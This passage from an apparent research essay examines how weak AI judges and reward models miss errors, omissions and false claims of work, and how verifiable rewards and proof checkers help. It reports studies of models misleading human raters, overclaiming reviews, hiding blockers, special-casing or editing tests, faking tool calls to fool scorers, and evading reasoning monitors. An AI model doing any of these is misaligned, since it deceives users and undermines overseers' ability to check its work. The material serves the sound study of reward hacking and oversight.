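Cao and colleagues also asked the judges to compare the answers on 87 qualities. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Agreement was 92% for harmfulness but only 66% for whether the final answer was correct and 64% for factual accuracy. At least one judge must therefore have been wrong about the final answer in about a third of those comparisons.

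In one pair of answers about self-care after a tooth extraction, the first recommended flossing and keeping the mouth from getting too dry, and the second just said to see a professional. Of the 21 judges, 17 found the first more specific and none consistently found the second more specific, yet they split 8 to 13 on which was better overall. A judge can easily see that advice is specific without knowing whether flossing near the wound is safe.

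### Better policies make less visible mistakes

The share of errors a judge catches also depends on which model made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge all the solutions, including its own. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one.

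The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious errors. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong result. The pattern held for nearly all judges and in all three subjects.

A judge's catch rate can therefore fall during training even if the judge stays the same and the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. In the worked example, the catch rate had to exceed the rate of wrongly failed answers by 50 percentage points, which is possible for a judge that catches 68% of errors but not for one that catches 17%. A stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes, so the share of wrong answers among those the judge accepts may still fall, but the judge gives little signal for correcting the mistakes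 that remain.

Harder problems made judges reject more right answers but did not consistently change how many wrong ones they caught. Judges tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a right answer to a hard problem.

More capable judges were generally more accurate, but their advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) leveled off at around 65%. On hard reasoning problems it was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Developers can also use judges to filter a trained model's answers. When those answers came from strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o barely improved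 the results.

A developer could try to correct for a weak judge's errors by comparing some of its verdicts with trusted labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The result is about measuring a model, not training one, but developers need such measurements to find out how often their judge is wrong.

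### When training made people accept more wrong answers

The studies above tested judges on answers from models that had not been trained to score well with those judges. An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), measured how reward training changed the errors of human judges. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program.

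After reinforcement learning, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try, but failed others.

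Evaluators with more time might have caught more, and the policies were small models by today's standards. The developers hadn't asked the policies to mislead anyone. If a persuasive wrong answer scores higher than an unpersuasive one, reward training makes answers more persuasive wherever correctness is harder to improve. Training can also produce wording that raises a judge's score regardless of content, so catch rates measured before training are probably too optimistic.

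### Answers that agree with the judge's mistakes

A judge that lacks the right answer may give right and wrong answers the same score. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer does worse, because it rejects the right answer and accepts any answer that repeats its mistake. Repair shops charged the most when a customer arrived with a wrong diagnosis, and a policy can similarly score higher by repeating the judge's mistake than by correcting it.

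Krumdick and colleagues measured part of this effect by giving judges their own answers as the reference solution. In comparisons between a right and a wrong answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the human markers rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Phi 4's agreement on questions it had got wrong was −0.08, slightly worse than chance, with or without its own answer.

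They also gave the judges reference solutions that people had edited to contain an error. Averaged over the five judges, agreement on single answers fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with an incorrect one. With a solution to an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50, so the judges were much better at ignoring irrelevant text than a plausible mistake. Occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

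Mistakes can enter unnoticed through the reference answers given to a judge. Of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the older benchmark, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Judges that rely on the same flawed reference inherit its error, so they can agree with each other and all be wrong.

The judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading their own work than when grading other models' work. Shared mistakes would explain this, but so could a preference for their own style. Starting the judge and the policy from the same model may avoid the training failures that Malik and colleagues saw, but it probably makes them more likely to share mistakes.

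In training, a mistake that the reward model shares with the policy does more harm than one it fails to notice. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a safe database setting as dangerous. The policy might begin by recommending the setting half the time, but each update makes that correct recommendation rarer. The reward model is worse than chance on this topic, and in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, worse-than-chance judging was enough to destroy a policy's ability.

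### Why omissions are harder to see than false statements

Suppose an answer fixes the misspelled file name in the nightly job but doesn't mention that the data from the failed nights is missing. Every sentence in the answer is true, so a judge that checks it line by line will miss the omission.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this precise for lists of acceptable items. Suppose a reviewer can say with certainty whether any item belongs on the list, but only if they think to ask about it. They can remove every wrong item, because those are already on the list. To find a missing item, however, they must first think of it. Knowing how many items there should be would reveal that some are missing, but not which ones.

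Leike's claim is weakest for omissions. To notice that something is missing, the judge has to produce part of the answer itself, and it is less able to do that than the policy.

Models can struggle to spot omissions even when they have the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to software. The paper scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of missing lines found with the share of listed lines that were in fact missing.

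The best model at finding missing lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71%. GPT-4o averaged 42%, and Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, averaged 15%. No model scored above 40% at finding missing lines in software changes. When the researchers added unrelated lines to the documents instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all of the additions in poems and scored at least 86% on software changes.

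Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism, which relates each word to other words in the input. A deleted line leaves nothing for the mechanism to attend to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, which fits their explanation. But the marker also shows where the deletions are, which would help any reader, so the result doesn't establish that attention is the cause.

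These models date from 2025 or earlier. A simple file-comparison program solves the task perfectly, but a judge usually has no complete version to compare an answer with, and it has to notice missing ideas as well as missing lines.

### Missing facts in medical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied such omissions in medical notes, which some clinics now have AI systems write from recorded consultations. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in notes like these. The researchers prepared notes, checked them against the transcripts, and then made 293 versions that each lacked one fact and 202 that each had one fact added or altered.

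The researchers tested the judges in two ways. In the first, the judge scored both the original note and the flawed version, and the researchers counted how often the flawed one scored lower, with ties counting as half. In the second, the judge saw a single note with its transcript and decided whether to flag it.

| Task given to the judge | Flawed note scored lower: fact added or altered | Flawed note scored lower: fact missing | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Correct notes flagged |
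|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy, yes or no | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Check accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| The same, scored from 0 to 10 | 90% | 59% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| The same, combining eight scores | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each one separately | – | – | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure within a single prompt | – | – | 36.9% | 6.2% |

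With an ordinary prompt, the judges were good at recognizing added or altered facts but performed close to chance on missing ones. When asked about completeness, the yes-or-no judge flagged far more notes, but many of the additional notes it flagged were correct. Rewording the prompt, optimizing it with a program, and combining several verdicts had similarly limited effects.

The best ordinary judge was somewhat more sensitive to important omissions. It scored the flawed note lower in 68% of pairs when the missing fact was critical and 57% when it was peripheral. The rate fell to 53%, whatever the fact's importance, when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere, such as an examination finding left out of the examination section but referred to in the conclusion.

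Results improved when the judge listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. The judge could then answer a yes-or-no question about each fact instead of one open question about what was missing. But the better of the two versions still missed more than 60% of the omissions, and its catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 31 percentage points. Fox and colleagues chose the thresholds for both versions after seeing the data. On a smaller set that no prompt optimizer had used, the version with separate checks caught 20.6% of omissions and flagged 2.1% of correct notes.

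To keep costs down, the ordinary judges had to answer briefly and without extended reasoning. A Gemini judge with the same scoring prompt did better. It caught about 20% of omissions while flagging at most 4% of correct notes, though it too was much better at spotting added or altered facts than omissions. Fox works for Composo, which runs such judges commercially. Composo's own judge was among those that did poorly, so commercial interest is less likely to have shaped the main finding.

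Human reviewers may not share the tendency to miss omissions more often than false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate. That study involved a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Listing facts first works for medical notes because the transcript contains everything the note could include. It should also work for summaries and answers based on a supplied document. A request for advice has no such source, so the judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain. A weaker judge's list will probably omit the same difficult points as a shallow answer.

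### From what a weaker judge catches to what it misses

The experiments used different judges and measures, so this order is approximate.

1. **Text that does not belong.** Models found nearly every unrelated line that Fu and colleagues added to poems.
2. **Visible qualities, such as how specific an answer is.** Judges in the study by Cao and colleagues usually agreed on these even when they preferred different answers.
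3. **False statements that a supplied source contradicts.** The ordinary judges of medical notes scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs.
4. **Errors that show on the surface of the reasoning.** These were common in the work of weaker models, and one judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions.
5. **Wrong answers to questions the judge can answer.** Unaided judges agreed only moderately with the human markers of Krumdick and colleagues.
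6. **Wrong answers that look more polished than the right one.** The 21 judges chose the plain right answer 65% of the time on average, and some usually chose the wrong one.
7. **Consistent reasoning from an early mistake.** The judge that caught 68% of a weak model's errors caught 17% of a strong model's.
8. **Wrong answers to questions the judge cannot answer.** Without a correct solution to compare with, agreement was close to chance.
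9. **Missing facts.** Most ordinary judges flagged incomplete medical notes hardly more often than complete ones.
10. **Mistakes that the judge shares.** A judge with a wrong reference solution tends to reject the right answer, so training can reinforce the error.

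## Claims of work that was not done

A judge can recognize a false claim of work, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", with only a record of what the policy did, whereas recognizing a wrong answer requires some knowledge of the subject. A weak judge could therefore catch overcharging more easily than most other failures, but only if it has the record. Judges of text commonly see just the prompt and the answer.

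Overcharging in text takes two forms. A model may report work it didn't do, or it may leave out that something blocked the work, so that the reader assumes the work is finished. The second form can mislead the reader even if every sentence in the answer is true.

### From o3 to the models of 2026

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce described an early case in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have run code for users, although it had no tool for doing so. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI later blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

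Newer models still do this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the behavior "blocker deception". Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models also track false claims of completion, and the one for Claude Opus 5 says the model can pass on claims from other agents without checking them.

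### How often agents overstate their work

Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The files fit in each model's context window, and nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating. The researchers counted a file as opened if the model had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, the models left some files unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they then told the user, for six of the models and for all 12 together.

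| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

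Among the incomplete reviews, 80% misled the user in one of the two ways. Claude Opus 5 did so only with explicit false claims, while Grok-4.6 mostly left the gap unmentioned. A judge that looks only for false sentences would catch Claude Opus 5 far more often than Grok-4.6. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models after its work on o3's false claims, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

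Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Rates in everyday use are therefore probably lower.

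*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked at customer-service agents that had failed at tasks such as changing a flight booking. The database showed whether the change had happened. Agents claimed success in 45% of failures in the airline setting and 48% in the retail setting, but in only 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

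This resembles the Athens taxi study, where drivers inflated the bill mostly for foreigners, who seemed unable to check it. But the 3% is based on 15 cases in a single setting, and telecom tasks may differ from the others in ways besides what the customer can check.

### When a tool fails

A model that hits an obstacle can report it or cover it up. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. For example, an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Human raters read 3,600 responses.

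With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 23% of responses. Telling them to be open about failures reduced this to 9%, and requiring each response to state its status, evidence, limitations and next step under separate headings reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 75% to 99%. Zhu and colleagues did not test cases where the tool had worked, so the headings might also make models too reluctant to report real successes.

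The rate of false claims depended heavily on the user's request. Among the first three models tested, it was close to zero under the ordinary prompt when the user asked neutrally or just urgently, but reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool returns an explicit error, but mostly invent results when they have to infer the failure. In an older study, however, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents that couldn't open a file usually guessed its contents and did not report the problem.

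Pressure can also change what an agent reports without changing what it knows. In one *DecepEval* (2026) case, an agent had found a defect in its code but was warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. It then overstated how much it had finished.

### A coding answer with and without the test log

Suppose a user asks a policy to correct the script for the nightly job and run the tests. The policy writes the same correct script in every case, but it can run the tests or skip them, and it can be honest about skipping them or not. Running the tests costs it 1 point in training. The judge gives 8 points to an answer with tested code, 6 to one that admits the tests were not run, and 2 to one that it catches in a false claim. (The numbers are illustrative.)

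| What the policy does | Net reward without the log | Net reward with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports that they pass | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Skips the tests and reports that they pass | 8 | 2 |
| Skips the tests and admits it | 6 | 6 |

Without the log, the first two answers are identical, so any judge must give them the same score. Training then favors the false claim, because it avoids the work of running the tests. The judge also favors tested code, so it rewards answers that claim the code was tested, which makes the problem worse.

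When the judge reads the log correctly, a true claim earns more than a false one, but a weak judge may misread it. Let q be the share of false claims that the judge catches and f the share of true ones that it wrongly treats as false. A false claim now nets 8 − 6q on average and a true one 7 − 6f, so running the tests gives the higher reward if q − f is more than 1/6. This threshold is much lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example because running the tests reduces the reward by only 1, while the penalty for a claim judged false is 6.

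If the test program is broken, the policy can only make a false claim or admit the obstacle. Admitting the obstacle is the better choice for the policy only if 8 − 6q is less than 6, so q has to exceed 1/3. A judge that catches a quarter of false claims and makes no false accusations would therefore train the policy to run tests when it can and to falsely claim it ran them when it can't.

The developer should raise the reward for an admission from 6 to 7 points only where the work was impossible, which is how OpenAI used such a reward for o3. If the increase applied everywhere, the policy would get the same reward for skipping the tests and admitting it as for running them, so training would not favor running them.

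Real judges may undervalue admissions of failure more than in this example. Advani had five language models read the full record of customer-service conversations and rate how likely the agent was to have failed. When one agent admitted failing and another failed but claimed success, the models rated the honest agent more likely to have failed 70% to 82% of the time. Rewards based on such ratings would train a policy to hide its failures.

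Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't require the judge to prefer false claims. If training tasks are easy, the policy always does the work it reports, so the reward never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears only later, on longer tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming it. They did not test either explanation in their study.

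### What judges do with a log

A log helps only if the judge uses it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where an agent had to follow six steps, such as checking that an order was eligible before refunding it. He then copied correct runs and introduced one fault into each copy. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's final reply was unchanged.

Given only the request and the reply, a judge with 14 billion parameters flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

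The log did not help the judge check the reply itself. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim that it had also canceled a subscription. The judge with the log caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. It typically confirmed that the agent had followed the six steps and then approved the run. So a judge can verify the work and still miss a claim of extra work, the closest match here to a padded bill.

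A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when it was given the log. A reward model that behaved this way would have q and f both close to 1, and the log would be useless. Mohammadi tested this judge with only one prompt, so the cause could be the prompt rather than the judge's size.

Advani's judges did much worse, although most of them saw the agent's actions too. The best of the five was more suspicious of a false success than of a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the judges to go through the conversation step by step did not help, and neither did giving them the correct task specification. They tended to trust confident closing messages.

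Mohammadi's judge had an easier job than Advani's judges because it could compare each run with a short written procedure, while they had to work out whether a series of actions had achieved what the customer wanted. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk by itself, the model's mistakes were also harder to find from the log. The judge with the log flagged 6 of 13 faulty runs and 4 of 47 others, while the judge without it flagged 11 of the faulty runs and 18 of the others. In all 13 faulty runs, the model stopped too early, which also changed the reply.

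A simple program that weighs the words and phrases in an agent's messages scored 83%, better than Advani's judges. When it flagged a tenth of all conversations for human review, it found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. But it would make a poor reward, because a policy could learn to avoid the telltale wording. Rewriting honest messages in a confident style changed the verdict in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, for both the program and the judges.

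A developer could also let the judge gather its own evidence. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) let two judges run the programs they were assessing. One ran the program in 42% of cases and the other in 22% (11 of 50), and they decided the rest by reading. The developer therefore also needs a log of the judge's work, or has to run the program automatically and give the judge the result.

### Checking citations against the source

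Citations raise the same problem, since a judge that can't see a source can't check whether an answer represents it correctly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts, because the reply sounds careful. When given the passages, the judge found that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

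Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested three judges on labeled claims, with and without the source. Balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. This helps developers with weak judges, since supplying a document is usually easier than training a better judge.

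With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still caught 98% of the errors it caught with the whole document. Someone still has to select the right part, and other material can do harm. When the judge saw a correct reference summary alongside a news article, it lost most of the precision it had gained from the article, perhaps because it treated any difference from the reference as a mistake.

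For some texts, the checker can be a model that doesn't generate text. Kumar and colleagues also used a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another, and had it match each claim to a passage. It found 93% of the errors, about as many as the language model that was given the source (92%), and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase their source, it was barely better than guessing.

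Automatic checks can disagree even when they use the same record. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based check counted 21% of 1,917 answers as supported by the tool log, while a language model given the same log accepted 6%. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09).

Bad feedback can also be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of instructions met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without comments raised it to 87%.

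### What a log leaves open

A log of the policy's actions, like the old part a mechanic leaves in the customer's trunk, shows what was done but not whether the work was needed or sufficient. If the log records twelve passing tests, the evaluator can tell that the script passed them, but not whether any of them would have detected the missing data from the failed nights, or whether the user needed all twelve.

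An agent can also open a file without reading most of it. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, 18% of the agents that opened every file saw less than half of the lines. When an agent had seen every line needed to identify a planted defect, it still left the defect out of its report 17% of the time.

Rewarding logged work can also lead a policy that can no longer claim tests it didn't run to run unnecessary ones instead. Checking a mechanic's work can cause the same shift from overcharging to overtreatment. In one of Advani's experiments, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions and tended to treat a longer list as evidence of success. Among people, verifiability failed mainly because sellers rarely chose equal markups, and logging work doesn't equalize a policy's rewards for short and long answers.

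The record also has to be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into how OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Similarly, a mechanic can leave an old part in the trunk as proof of a repair when the part came from another car. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log and keep it where the policy can't edit it.

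### Written reasoning is not a log

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge may be able to read it. But the policy also writes the reasoning, so "the tests pass" is no better evidence there than in the answer. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length, claimed success after failing more often than any other model. Its reasoning typically explained why the customer's request should have gone through, without checking whether it had.

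A model's reasoning can still reveal a shortcut that its answer hides, but developers can't rely on it to do so. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning enough to make that reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of its alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

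OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to report when they take shortcuts or break instructions. If a judge rewards a confession only for sounding candid, the model can learn to leave out the worst of what it did, so the judge needs some independent record to check the confession against.

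## Rewarding verified outcomes

An evaluator cannot tell from a log of the policy's work whether the work was sufficient. In the laboratory market, liability was the rule that got customers the treatment they needed. The closest equivalent in training is to reward the policy only when a check shows that it has solved the problem. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program scores each output, typically giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

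### How a simple program can score a stronger policy

The simplest check is a program that compares the policy's final answer with a known one and ignores the working. Formulas need more preparation because two that look different can be equivalent. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had this difficulty with the 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They supplied values for the quantities in each problem and asked for the resulting number, which avoided the errors a language model would have made in comparing each formula with the expert's. For example, one expert had asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the solid and asks for the rate at two axion masses, and the pair of numbers would be very hard to guess.

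For software, the checker runs the code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes the usual arrangement. Developers give the policy a bug report from a real project and the project's code as it stood before the fix. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. The policy earns the reward if its version passes. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can use this method on a very large number of tasks.

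Both checkers work without any knowledge of physics or programming beyond what someone has already written into the reference answer or the tests. The checker can therefore be far weaker than the policy, but only on problems that someone has already solved or knows how to test.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle remove that limit. They read a proof in a formal language and confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The policy has to write out every step, including those a mathematician would skip. The checker doesn't need to judge whether the argument is clever or even plausible, so it can confirm a result that nobody knew before. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, sometimes for users with no formal expertise in the subject.

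### Hard to find, quick to check

One of the clearest cases from 2026 hardly needs a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable:

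F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). School algebra is enough to check the outputs by substitution. For the second input, for example, the output's last coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The determinant takes longer to calculate by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it in a moment.

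Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao (2026) points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the determinant of such a map could have over a thousand terms that vary from point to point. All of these had to cancel, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

A judge that could never have found this map can still score it correctly. But the check gives no credit for a promising attempt, so a policy that never succeeds gets no signal from it. A valid counterexample would also earn the same reward with or without an explanation. The bare formula looked to Tao like a "massive miracle", and he wrote a long post deriving it from the multiplication of simpler polynomials, but including that derivation would not increase the reward.

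### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose a developer wants a proof or disproof of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the developer leaves out "greater than 2", the policy can disprove the statement by showing that 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker will accept this disproof, and the policy will earn the full reward without settling the conjecture.

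Definitions can contain similar slips. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the new map in Isabelle, independently of the Lean proofs that appeared on the same day. They verified the calculation and also proved in Isabelle that the entries of their formal Jacobian were correct.

Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it still takes someone who understands the subject. The developer also needs to set the statement in advance, because a policy that chooses its own can pick one that is easy to prove.

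### Tests that cover too little

Tests show only that a program works in the cases they cover. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. One task concerned how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five of the submitted solutions did not convert other kinds of password, such as a number, to text, and passed anyway.

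Yu and colleagues used language models to strengthen the tests in two stages. The models first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. They then wrote plausible but wrong solutions that passed, and further tests to reject them. Thirty leading coding agents had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

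If the new tests are right, 189 of that agent's 500 attempts failed, and the old tests caught 106 of those failures, or 56%. That is barely above the 50% that a checker needed to catch in the worked example, even if it never failed a good answer.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks on a harder benchmark, where the best agent solved only 46% of tasks.

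Adding tests can catch a larger share of failures, but it can also reject a larger share of good answers. For example, a test that requires the exact wording of an error message will fail a correct program that words it differently. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. They revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation.

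### Passing the tests without solving the task

A policy can also write code that passes the tests without doing the task, which programmers call special-casing. If a test of the nightly job expects a report with 312 rows, a script that always writes 312 rows will pass.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat in this way. They changed tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a function that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. They told models to follow the written task and to stop if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those from a set of shorter programming problems. Besides special-casing, some models edited the tests or redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

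Several precautions helped, though none worked everywhere:

- **Hiding the tests** reduced cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests avoided this loss, but still allowed special-casing.
- **Stricter instructions** cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on a set of SWE-bench tasks.
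- **An option to stop and ask for human help** lowered GPT-5's rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of another set of coding problems, and on 20% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

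A program that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones may just have a bug. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a solution as cheating only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed values designed to pass them. If the reward depends only on the visible tests, training reinforces the buggy program and the cheating one equally. Hiding the tests prevents the cheating but doesn't catch the bug, which requires tests that cover more cases.

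Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports figures from training. On a large group of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by obtaining answers or hidden tests in about 0.06% of sampled attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But when it was compared with recent models on shared tasks, a classifier flagged it for trying to do this in roughly 20% of attempts. The low success rate therefore depends heavily on keeping the answers inaccessible. Gui similarly found that almost every model tested looked for the answer, even when there was none to find.

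Anthropic had more trouble with tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of these showed a login page but supplied no password, and the training rewarded the model for guessing one. About half of the environments for such tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic had looked for loopholes beforehand, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them. It has since found that weaker models discover more loopholes with more computing time and better instructions.

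### When the reference answer is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several of their physics problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The model had answered all of these problems correctly, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50.

Errors in the answer key matter more as the policy improves. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the policy never makes the same mistakes. If the policy is right half the time, about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, the figure is about 71%. A developer with a strong policy should therefore recheck the problems on which it consistently disagrees with the key.

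A wrong reference answer does little damage in training if the policy never matches it, because every attempt then scores 0 and equal scores produce no update. Like a judge's own mistakes, it does harm when the policy sometimes makes the same mistake. The policy is probably most likely to share subtle errors, such as a missing factor of two.

Even with a correct answer key, numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is sound, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns. This matters to a reader who wants to reuse the derivation. A proof checker would catch a faulty step, but someone would first have to write the derivation in a formal language.

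### Scoring advice after its consequences

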